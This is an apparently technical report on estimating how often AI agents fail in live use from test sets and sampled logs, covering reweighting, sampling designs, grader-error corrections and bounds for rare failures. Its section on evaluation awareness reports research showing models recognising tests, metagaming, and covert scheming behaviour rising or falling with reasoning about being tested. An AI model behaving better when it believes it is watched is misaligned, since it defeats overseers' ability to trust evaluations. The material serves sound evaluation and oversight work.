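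Reweighting by access assumes test tasks and live sessions with the same access are alike in everything else that affects failure. Pearl and Bareinboim show how such an assumption can be wrong by changing one detail of their example. Suppose the Los Angeles trial had recorded language skill instead of age. Language skill has no influence on the treatment, but it tends to go with age. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be older than Angelenos with the same level and so respond differently, in which case weighting by language skill would give the wrong answer.

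Pearl and Bareinboim track such problems with selection diagrams, which chart causes and effects and mark each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. In a diagram for the invented company, arrows would run from the kind of session and the configuration to the outcome. A marker on the kind of session would mean that live users may bring a different mix of sessions, which reweighting corrects. Reweighting does not correct the problem shown by a marker on the outcome, which is that the agent may act differently in the two settings even in the same kind of session. Reweighting works only if the strata block every causal path from a marker to the outcome, a property called S-admissibility. Leaving out a marker assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations. The data often cannot test that assumption, because the same data can fit diagrams that require different formulas.

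The company's test writers wanted to find failures, so they put traps in many of the shell tasks, such as a backup folder with almost the same name as the folder to delete. Let $u$ record whether a task contains a trap. The failure rate in a stratum then depends on how common traps are:

$$r_h^{\text{test}} = \sum_u P_{\text{test}}(u \mid h)\, r_{h,u}$$

Suppose 200 of the 300 shell tasks contain a trap and all 18 failures occurred in those 200, a rate of 9%. If only 1% of live shell sessions contain a trap, the live rate for shell sessions is 0.09%, not 6%. Multiplying by the 2% live share corrects for having too many shell tasks, but not for too many traps among them. The excess of traps could explain why the 0.31% estimate, about 3,100 harmful events per million sessions, is so much higher than the 30 or so per million assumed in the earlier illustration.

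The company could treat traps as a separate stratum, but someone would have to recognise them in the logs to find out how often they occur in live use. The traps in the tests would also have to be about as tempting as the real ones. If the test writers used the worst folder name they could think of, their trap is probably more tempting than most real ones.

Strata should also be defined by facts that the new configuration can't change. Suppose the agent can ask for shell access partway through an editing session, and the shell stratum consists entirely of sessions in which the user agrees. The old model got shell access in 2% of sessions, but the new one asks more often and gets it in 6%. With the same test rates, the company would forecast 0.31% using the old shares and 0.52% using the new ones. Pearl and Bareinboim's general rule is to weight such strata by the shares that would occur under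 the new treatment.

Efficacy also depends on the mix, though less directly. Suppose the same tasks, run with the safeguard off, give 90 failures with shell access and still one in editing. The safeguard's efficacy is 79% on the test set but 61% when the results are weighted by live shares, because a larger share of live failures comes from editing sessions, where the safeguard does nothing. If the safeguard prevented the same share of failures in every stratum, its efficacy would be the same for any mix, even if the incidence figures were wrong.

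### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition changes how the model behaves, the same-behaviour condition fails, even if the test tasks match live sessions in every other way.

Medicine has a close parallel in trial engagement effects, which come from taking part in a trial rather than from the treatment, as when patients change their habits because researchers are watching them. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, show that a trial can still yield the treatment's effect in ordinary care if taking part does not interact with the treatment. For instance, if participation shifts the outcome by the same amount in both arms, the difference between the arms carries over but the outcome levels do not.

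If awareness of being tested lowers the event rate by the same proportion with and without the safeguard, the efficacy estimate can still be right even though the incidence estimates are wrong. Suppose the live rate would be 50 events per million sessions without the safeguard and 10 with it. If awareness halves both rates in testing, the company measures 25 and 5, and the estimated efficacy is still 80%. Now suppose that 40 of the 50 events are reckless deletions, which the safeguard catches, and the other 10 are honest mistakes, which it misses. A model that is more careful when it knows it is being tested might avoid every reckless deletion. The company would then measure 10 events per million with or without the safeguard and conclude that the safeguard is useless.

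Williams and colleagues measured three signs of evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the most direct measurement, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the full record of each run and classified it as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and 5.12% of resampled conversations, in which GPT-5.2 had written a new reply to a real user. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how overseers will judge it.

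| GPT-5.2 runs | Detector labels the run a test | Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Resampled conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
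| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

The detector's near-perfect score shows that the model can recognise these tests when asked, but not that it was thinking about whether they were tests while it worked. The mathematics problems are almost always recognisable, but the model rarely reasoned about oversight while solving them. The detector also had an easy task, relying largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The production conversations it mislabelled as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

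A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in its models' internal activity. Anthropic found them in about 26% of problems from the coding test SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

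None of these figures measures a change in behaviour. The best evidence of such a change comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. This suggests that awareness of being tested can lower the failure rate in a test. The experiments do not give the rate in live use, because live sessions differ from tests in many other ways.

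The similar rates for production and resampled conversations are encouraging, since a model must be able to tell two settings apart to deliberately act differently in them. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, so the comparison did not test whether a new model would notice that another model had written the previous replies.

### Restricting the claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose adjusting the claim to fit the evidence. Let $P_T$ be the rate of some behaviour in settings that look like tests, and $P_D$ the rate when the same tasks look like ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential is

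$$\text{ED} = P_T - P_D$$

and it is negative when the model misbehaves more in ordinary use. The definition does not depend on why the rates differ. In research by AISI, for example, sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their messages as questions, and test recognition need not have played any part in that.

Testers have to measure misbehavior separately in test-like and ordinary settings, because an average over both cannot show the differential, however many runs go into it. Suppose one model misbehaves in every test-like setting and never in ordinary ones, while another misbehaves half the time in both. An evaluation that mixes the settings equally gives both models a score of 50%, although their differentials are 1 and 0.

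How much of a claim still holds then depends on its form. An existence claim, such as "the agent can delete files outside the folder when it has shell access", still holds for the conditions tested. A prevalence claim, such as "0.31% of sessions will involve a harmful deletion", becomes weaker, because the test only narrows the range of plausible live rates. A threshold claim, such as "fewer than 1% of sessions", may have to be dropped. In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims a live rate of no more than 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the live rate is 25%, and the claim is false even though the model passed the test. The paper treats the claim as weakened until someone can estimate the differential.

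A proposed audit called TRACE would estimate the differential. Auditors write down the exact claim, build ordinary-looking versions of the test tasks, and check whether independent raters can tell the two sets apart. They run the same version of the model on both sets, then remove suspicious cues one at a time to see which ones change its behaviour. Their report presents the original claim alongside the restricted one. For the invented company, an ordinary-looking version might put a task inside a real project with a hurried, badly spelled request.

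The main difficulty is deciding what counts as ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that if the developer alone decides, the audit may end up supporting whatever the developer had already planned to claim. Some test tasks have no ordinary version. Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied TRACE only to published accounts of three earlier cases, without new measurements, so it is still unclear how well the audit works in practice.

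Their scale for comparing differentials also suits common behaviours better than rare harms. It divides the differential by the typical spread of individual scores, which for a rare yes-or-no event is large compared with its rate. If the rate of harm is 0.31% in the company's tests and 1% in live use, harm is more than three times as common in live use, but the scaled differential is under 0.1. Even 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect. They recommend reporting the raw differential as well, but for rare events the ratio of the two rates is more useful than either.

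### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

The company usually can't check the same-behaviour condition before release, but it can work out how wrong the condition would have to be to change a decision. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, provide a method for this. For a yes-or-no outcome, it multiplies the odds of failure in each stratum by a factor $e^{\eta}$:

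$$r_h^{\text{live}} = \frac{e^{\eta}\, r_h^{\text{test}}}{e^{\eta}\, r_h^{\text{test}} + 1 - r_h^{\text{test}}}$$

When $\eta = 0$, the factor is 1 and the condition holds. The test data contain no information about $\eta$, so the analyst tries a wide range of values and reports all the results. The method also allows a different factor for each treatment. The company would need this to estimate efficacy, since awareness might suppress more failures with the safeguard off than with it on.

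Multiplying the odds cannot change a rate of zero, so the read-only stratum would stay at zero whatever factor the company tried. A standard correction is to add half a failure and one task to each stratum. Williams and colleagues also use this correction for their counts.

| Factor applied to the odds | Live rate from the raw counts | Live rate with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.11% |
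| 1 | 0.31% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 9.7% |

The claim that fewer than 1% of sessions will involve the harmful event holds for any factor up to about 3.5 with the raw counts, but fails even at a factor of 1 with the correction. The correction is mild, so the company does not have enough evidence for the claim, whatever it believes about evaluation awareness. If it had results from past releases, it could compare their live rates with the reweighted test rates to choose a plausible range of factors.

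When the company has no evidence about a stratum, it can still calculate bounds on the overall failure rate. The failure rate in the 3% of sessions with cloud storage could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the other 97% have the reweighted rate of 0.31%, the overall rate is between 0.30% and 3.3%. If the company also assumes that cloud sessions fail no more often than the shell tasks did, the upper bound falls to 0.48%. Reviewers can then see how much the upper bound depends on that assumption and decide whether they accept it.

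The company cannot yet treat the whole test result as an upper bound on the failure rate in real work, even though the test tasks are harder. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept such bounds when the test conditions make the behaviour more likely. Here, traps raise the failure rate in tests, but evaluation awareness may lower it, and the company does not know which effect is larger. Before relying on the bound, it would have to measure the effect of awareness or make the tasks hard to recognise as tests.

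Sometimes an engineering change can replace an assumption. Read-only sessions contribute 4.1 percentage points of uncertainty, and the company would need about 2,100 read-only tasks without a failure to reduce that to 0.1. It could instead have the operating system block all writing in those sessions. If the block works and is also on in live use, the failure rate in those sessions is zero regardless of how the model behaves.

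## Sampling tests and logs to estimate how often failures occur

To apply the reweighting formula, the invented company needs each stratum's share of live sessions, which it has to get from its logs. The logs also contain evidence of how often the present system, with the old model and no safeguard, does harm. That rate is the baseline for judging the release as a whole. But nobody can carefully read 200,000 sessions, so the company has to label a sample and estimate the total from it.

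### The sampling frame

A sample represents only the list that investigators draw it from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. For logs of an AI service, the frame usually leaves out much of the service's traffic. The ChatGPT data that Williams and colleagues used, for example, did not include users who had opted out, enterprise traffic or conversations with attached files.

Deleted logs are a worse problem, because the harm itself may lead to the deletion. A user who has just lost a week's work may delete the whole session, and an agent that wipes a disk can erase its log if the log is on that disk. The company can prevent the second kind of loss by copying each log to its own servers while the session runs.

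Suppose only 200,000 logs remain from a month's million sessions after such losses. If the remaining logs contain 70 harmful sessions per 100,000, and the rate is twice as high in the other 800,000 sessions, the overall rate is about 125 per 100,000. Labelling more of the remaining logs would not reveal the difference. The company can usually count sessions it isn't allowed to read, so it should record how many it lost for each reason and calculate how much they could change the overall rate.

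### What each design can support

A convenience set is a collection of cases that were not selected by a known random process, such as bug reports, written test tasks or the company's 12 past incidents. It can show that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how likely each case was to end up in the set. Even a trend in reports may mislead. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the share of views that go to banned content. That share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

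Investigators sometimes forecast live failure rates from such a test set by comparing its results with live rates for earlier models. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. To forecast GPT-5.4's live rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category, on logarithmic scales, relating test results to live rates for three earlier models. The forecast for harassment was 47.6 cases per 100,000 turns, against a live rate of 63.4, and the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7, against a live rate of 11.4. With only three models to fit, one unusual result can move the line a long way.

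A uniform random sample gives every session in the frame the same chance of selection, so the failure rate in the sample is a direct estimate of the rate in the frame. The team has to record the size of the frame, the size of the sample, and what happened to every selected session, including any that the grader could not read. It also has to record whether it drew sessions or turns, because drawing turns makes long sessions more likely to be selected. The main drawback is that finding rare failures requires grading many sessions. If 70 sessions per 100,000 are harmful, a uniform sample of 4,000 will contain about three of them on average, and has a 6% chance of containing none.

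To take a stratified sample, the team divides sessions into groups (strata), labels a set number chosen at random from each, and records how many sessions each stratum contains and how many were labelled. This guarantees some evidence about small strata, such as sessions with shell access, but it improves the overall estimate only if failure rates differ between strata. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested this on a model that reads handwritten digits and gets about 1% of them wrong. Stratifying did no better than uniform sampling. With 100 labels, also favouring digits that a score marked as likely errors cut the mean squared error of the estimate to about a ninth.

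A sample that favours suspected failures is an enriched sample. It can still yield a rate if chance decides the selection and the team knows the odds. At Pinterest, a post's chance of selection on a given day is proportional to

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j + \epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views, $s_j$ is a risk score from an existing safety model, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every post selectable, however harmless the model rates it. Pinterest stores the probabilities with the sample. If the risk scores get worse, the intervals widen, but the estimate does not become biased. Had Pinterest simply reviewed the 1,000 highest-scoring posts, every other post would have had a selection probability of zero, and the reviews would say nothing about them.

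The team has to save those probabilities when it draws the sample. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark made from real long-running conversations, has one sample of user messages drawn in proportion to the traffic and others enriched with messages that seem to depend on something said much earlier. It records the group each message was drawn from and keeps that record unchanged, even if later checks show that the message belonged in another group. It calculates all its rates for the traffic from the proportional sample, because a plain average over the pooled samples would not give the rate for either the traffic or the enriched group. If a company reran an improved classifier over an old sample and saved only the new scores, it would lose the information it needs to calculate a rate.

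In two-phase sampling, a flag that takes little effort to run, such as a keyword search or a small model, first sorts every session in the frame into groups. A grader that takes more effort then labels some sessions from each group. The team records the size of each group and the number of sessions labelled in it, as it would for a stratified sample.

### The weighted estimate

Let $y_i$ equal 1 if session $i$ is harmful and 0 if not, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the session enters the sample, and let $S_i$ equal 1 if it does. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of harmful sessions is

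$$\hat{T} = \sum_i \frac{S_i\, y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Each harmful session in the sample counts as $1/\pi_i$ sessions, which is its design weight. Over all the samples that the design could produce, the average value of $S_i$ is $\pi_i$, so

$$E[\hat{T}] = \sum_i \frac{\pi_i\, y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_i y_i$$

which is the true total. The cancellation requires $\pi_i$ to be above zero for every harmful session. It does not require the flag to be any good, because a poor flag makes the estimate noisy without making it biased.

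In the invented example, the flag marks 2,000 of the 200,000 sessions. Reviewers label all of those and a random 2,000 of the rest. (The counts below replace the 30 events per million assumed earlier for the old model.)

| Group | Sessions | Labelled | Harmful | Design weight | Estimated harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 198,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
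| All | 200,000 | 4,000 | 41 | | 139 |

The estimate is 139 harmful sessions, or about 70 per 100,000. Ignoring the weights and dividing 41 by 4,000 would give over 1,000 per 100,000. Counting only the harmful sessions that were flagged would give 20 per 100,000. The flag's recall, the share of harmful sessions that it marks, is 40 out of 139, or about 29%.

The estimate depends heavily on one session, which contributes 99 of the 139. If reviewers had happened not to draw that session, the estimate would have been 40 and the flag would have seemed to catch every failure. A second such session would have raised the estimate to 238. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with real models that write insecure code, where some weighted estimates were far too high because one rare failure had appeared once.

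The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side is useless here because it runs from −54 to 332 harmful sessions, and reviewers have already seen 41. An exact binomial interval for one harmful session in 2,000 is 0.0013% to 0.28%, or about 3 to 551 of the unflagged sessions. Adding the 40 flagged ones gives a total of roughly 43 to 591, so the flag's recall could be anywhere from 7% to 94%.

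When selection probabilities vary a lot, analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the known size of the frame. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this method, called the Hájek estimator, to estimate the failure rates of code models because it is more stable. In the company's design, the weights add up to exactly 200,000, the size of the frame, so both methods give the same estimate.

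### Dividing the labels better

The company spent half its labels on the flagged 1% of sessions. The standard rule for minimising the standard error, Neyman allocation, sets the number of labels in each stratum in proportion to

$$N_h\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$$

where $N_h$ is the stratum's size and $r_h$ its failure rate. For the flagged group this is about 280, and for the rest about 4,430, so about 94% of the labels should go to unflagged sessions. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider the rule generally impractical for monitoring, because estimating the failure rates would itself take many labels. That matters less here, since a rough guess is enough. Even if the unflagged rate were a tenth of the estimate, the rule would still put 83% of the labels there.

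| Division of the 4,000 labels | Flagged | Not flagged | Standard error, in sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2,000 | 2,000 | 98 |
| Uniform sample, ignoring the flag | about 40 | about 3,960 | 83 |
| Neyman allocation | 240 | 3,760 | 73 |
| As in the example, but only unflagged sessions with a write or delete command | 2,000 | 2,000 of 20,000 | 30 |

On these figures, the company would have gotten a better estimate by ignoring its flag and sampling uniformly. It might still have good reason to label every flagged session, because that would give engineers 40 failures from that group to study, compared with about five under Neyman allocation.

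Choosing better strata helps far more than dividing the labels better among them. The harmful event requires the agent to delete or overwrite something. Suppose that, according to the command logs, only 20,000 of the unflagged sessions contain a command that could do this. Sampling 2,000 of those sessions lowers the design weight from 99 to 10 and should yield about ten harmful sessions instead of one, which narrows the range to about 88 to 224.

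This relies on the command log being complete, and a spot check cannot do much to confirm that. If reviewers read 300 of the other 178,000 sessions and found no harm, the full 178,000 could still include nearly 1,800 harmful sessions at the 95% confidence level. So the company would have to test the logging software directly.

### Clustering by user and session

Harmful sessions often cluster by user, because one user's sessions share the same habits and folder layout. If the company samples individual sessions and wants only the number of harmful ones in these logs, the weighted estimate and its interval already account for this clustering. The company has to account for it separately if it samples whole users or forecasts the number for another month.

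Suppose reviewers save time by drawing 100 users and reading 20 sessions from each. If $m$ is the number of sessions per user and $\rho$ the correlation between sessions of the same user, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The 2,000 sessions then provide only as much information as about 420 independent ones, and the interval is more than twice as wide as the one the plain formula gives.

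Forecasts need the same care even if reviewers read every session. If the 40 flagged failures came from 40 different users, chance alone might change next month's count by about 12 in either direction. If they came from four users with ten failures each, the count could change by about 39, because gaining or losing one such user changes it by ten. Williams and colleagues calculate their error bars as if every turn were independent, so the bars are too narrow if heavy users account for many of the failures. Kaur also assumes roughly independent trials when calculating how much a clean test result proves.

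A common remedy is the cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws whole users at random, with replacement, recalculates the weighted estimate, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the estimate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples 82 scientific papers 10,000 times in this way because comparisons within one paper are related. The invented company can use this method only if its sample includes a user identifier, which can be a pseudonym. With just four affected users, even the bootstrap interval would be rough.

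### Correcting for grader error

So far every label has been correct. Suppose instead that a model grades all 200,000 sessions with the error rates assumed earlier, catching 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly marking 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful. If 139 sessions are harmful, the model will mark about 125 of those plus about 200 harmless ones. The raw rate of marked sessions will be about 163 per 100,000, more than twice the true rate of harmful ones.

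Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $c$ the share of harmful sessions that the grader catches (its sensitivity), $f$ its false-positive rate and $M$ the share of all sessions that it marks. Then

$$M = c\,\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{M - f}{c - f}.$$

The second equation is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical tests. Here it gives the correct rate, (0.1625% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 70 per 100,000.

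For a rare event, $f$ matters much more than $c$. Missing a tenth of the harmful sessions lowers the measured rate by at most a tenth, but a false-positive rate equal to the true rate roughly doubles it. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their model grader mainly to avoid false positives. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once $f$ exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, and for the invented company $f$ is over 60% of it.

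The company also has to measure $f$, which takes many human labels. If reviewers check 1,000 harmless sessions and find one false positive, the 95% interval for $f$ is 0.0025% to 0.56%, and the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 178 per 100,000. Estimating $f$ to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 96,000 labelled sessions. For one catalogue, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the grader's specificity (one minus its false-positive rate) from only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

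That study also showed its human labellers the model grader's verdict, and it acknowledges that this biases their labels towards the verdict. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), the human labeller scored 200 responses without seeing the model's labels. The grader caught 76% of the failures, and 81% of the responses it flagged were failures. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the acceptable responses. In a service where 0.07% of sessions are harmful, almost all the flags from a grader with that error rate would be false alarms.

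A grader might do better on ordinary sessions than on borderline answers, since harmless sessions are easier to judge. Its error rates therefore depend on the cases it sees. Dobi and colleagues measure these rates on a subsample from the same random draw as the main sample, rather than on a hand-picked set.

Correcting for a grader's errors doesn't work if the grader never marks a failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automatic quality gate of a deployed food-ordering agent. In 100 generated test conversations, the gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule, and it had no connection to the model that graded quality. That model often detected the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but none of those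 notes reached the gate. Notes like these could serve as the first-phase flag in a two-phase sample, in which reviewers read flagged conversations and a random selection of the unflagged ones.

Reusing a grader's error rates from one model to evaluate another can also bias a comparison between the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on a set of biology questions. The better model appeared worse with high confidence, because the grader was much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. The bias is proportional to $1/(c-f)$, so it is larger for weaker graders.

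The same mistake could ruin an efficacy estimate. Suppose the invented company's old and new models both do harm in 70 sessions per 100,000, but the new one writes tidier summaries and so triggers half as many false positives. Correcting the new model's figure with the old model's error rates would give about 14 per 100,000. The company would then report an 80% reduction in harm, even though the rate of harm had not changed.

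### Combining many model labels with few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a model grader without estimating its two error rates. Humans label a random subset of the sessions, and the model grades all of them. In its general form, called PPI++, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{sub}} + \lambda\left(\bar{G}_{\text{all}} - \bar{G}_{\text{sub}}\right)$$

where $\bar{Y}_{\text{sub}}$ is the rate of harm that humans find in the subset, and $\bar{G}_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar{G}_{\text{sub}}$ are the shares that the model marks in all sessions and in the subset. If the subset happens to contain unusually many sessions that the model marks, it probably contains too many harmful ones as well, and the second term adjusts the estimate downwards. Plain PPI sets $\lambda$ to 1, while PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance.

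Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen when the human labels are a random subset. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, in effect argue that the labels often come from an older or specially built set with a different share of failures, which biases PPI. Rogan–Gladen remains valid in that case as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) supports this. When the share of positive cases in the human-labelled set differed from the share in the data being evaluated, its own method was off by up to 14 percentage points and Rogan–Gladen by less than one.

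The choice therefore depends on where the human labels come from. The invented company can have people label a fresh random subset of its own logs, so it can use PPI++. If it had to reuse last year's labels, Rogan–Gladen would be safer, as long as the grader's error rates had not changed with the new model.

Both methods help most with common events. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets a team choose which cases humans check as results come in, and stop at any time without invalidating the confidence interval. It needed 616 human labels where the best competing method needed 742, but this was for a common event, with a rate of 55% and an interval ten percentage points wide. For rare events, Lee and colleagues give a condition under which the Rogan–Gladen estimator outperforms using the same number of human labels on a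 simple random sample. To meet that condition at 70 events per 100,000, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 99.93% on both, even with unlimited model labels.

The invented company's model grader falls well short of that, but the company can still use it to decide which sessions humans should read. The table compares four ways to allocate 4,000 human labels, assuming 139 sessions are harmful and the model marks 325.

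| Use of the human labels | Standard error, in sessions |
|---|---|
| Uniform sample, ignoring the model grader | 83 |
| Uniform sample with plain PPI | 102 |
| Uniform sample with PPI++ ($\lambda$ about 0.4) | 67 |
| All 325 marked sessions and a random 3,675 of the rest | 27 |

Plain PPI is worse than ignoring the model, because the 200 false positives add more noise than the correct marks remove. PPI++ gives the model's verdicts less weight and reduces the number of human labels needed by about a third. The two-phase sample does much better still, because humans check every marked session and remove all the false positives.

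The figure of 27 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. About 14 of the nearly 200,000 sessions the model leaves unmarked are harmful, so the random sample of 3,675 will usually contain none of the 14. Reviewers would then count 125 harmful sessions and could say only that the total is probably between 125 and 325.

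## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

The invented company's reviewers found some harmful sessions, but they may find none when they look for a more serious event. Suppose some customers give the coding agent access to their production database, the live database their business runs on, and the company wants to know how often the agent will delete one. The database servers record every deletion, so the company can check all 200,000 logged sessions without a grader, and it finds no deletions.

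### What zero events show

If the agent deletes a database in a fraction $p$ of sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance of finding no deletions in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the company cannot rule out at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 200,000 clean sessions, the bound is 1.5 deletions per 100,000 sessions, or 15 a month at a million sessions a month.

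The true rate could be anywhere from zero to that bound. To lower the bound to one deletion a month, the company would need three million sessions without a deletion, which is all of its traffic for three months.

The bound also depends on how the company searched for deletions. If the servers' records missed half of all deletions, the bound would double to 30 a month. If reviewers had instead read a random 4,000 sessions and found no deletions, it would be 750 a month. The old model produced these logs, so the bound applies to the new model only if the new model deletes databases no more often.

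### How much a clean result should change a belief

A reviewer may also want to know how strongly a clean result favours one rate over another. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the harm rate is high, divided by its probability if the rate is low. Let $p_u$ be the higher rate and $r\,p_u$ the lower one. Kaur mostly uses $r = 0.5$, because safety reports commonly claim to have halved a rate. For $n$ independent prompts with no failures, the ratio is

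$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r\,p_u}\right)^n.$$

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a reviewer considers it equally likely that a model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A clean run on all 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it lowers the reviewer's probability for the higher rate from 50% to 44%. A clean run would be weak evidence even if the alternative to the 1 in 1,000 rate were a model that never does harm, because a model with that rate has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts.

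To reduce the odds of the higher rate to a fraction $\tau$ of what they were, testers need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-r\,p_u)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

clean prompts. The table gives this number for a tenfold reduction, along with the ratios for zero failures and for one failure in 520 prompts. A ratio below 1 favours the lower rate.

| Higher rate | Ratio, no failures in 520 | Ratio, one failure in 520 | Clean prompts for a tenfold shift |
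|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 | 460,514 |

Kaur calculates that for 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above 0.13%, and weaker evidence when it is below. The arithmetic is right but easy to misread, because, as Kaur notes, even a single failure favours the lower rate when the higher rate is above 0.27%. At a rate of 1%, for example, a model should fail about five of the 520 prompts, so one failure is fewer than expected. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only between 0.13% and 0.27%. The comparison below 0.13% matters more for rare harms, because one failure then nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result hardly changes them.

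Kaur also argues that no test of feasible size can certify safety below a certain failure rate. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher of two candidate rates against the lower unless the higher rate is above about 1.4 per 100,000. But the 100,000-prompt limit is an assumption about budgets. OpenAI has graded samples of ChatGPT traffic seven times that size, which would lower the boundary to 0.2 per 100,000. The required sample still grows in inverse proportion to the rate, so a larger budget lowers the boundary without removing it.

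All of these figures assume independent trials, but prompts written from a shared template are not independent. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts contain roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. The 95% upper bound after a run with no failures then rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur regards this conversion as a rough guide and prefers to model the dependence directly. Published results often omit the information readers need to make such a correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response, with five responses sampled for each prompt. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

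### Whether adaptive search escapes the limit

Skilled attackers change their approach after each reply instead of working through a fixed list of prompts, and Kaur accepts that this can provide far more evidence per trial. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

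Those success rates are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the second rate. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the better campaign. Most reports of attacks give only a success rate, which is not enough to tell these cases apart. To measure the first rate, testers need to run the campaign on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, and record how often the campaign finds it. The measured rate will be too high if the model under test hides the ability when it recognises a test and the control does not.

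If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different expert or a fresh random seed, and with nothing carried over from the first.

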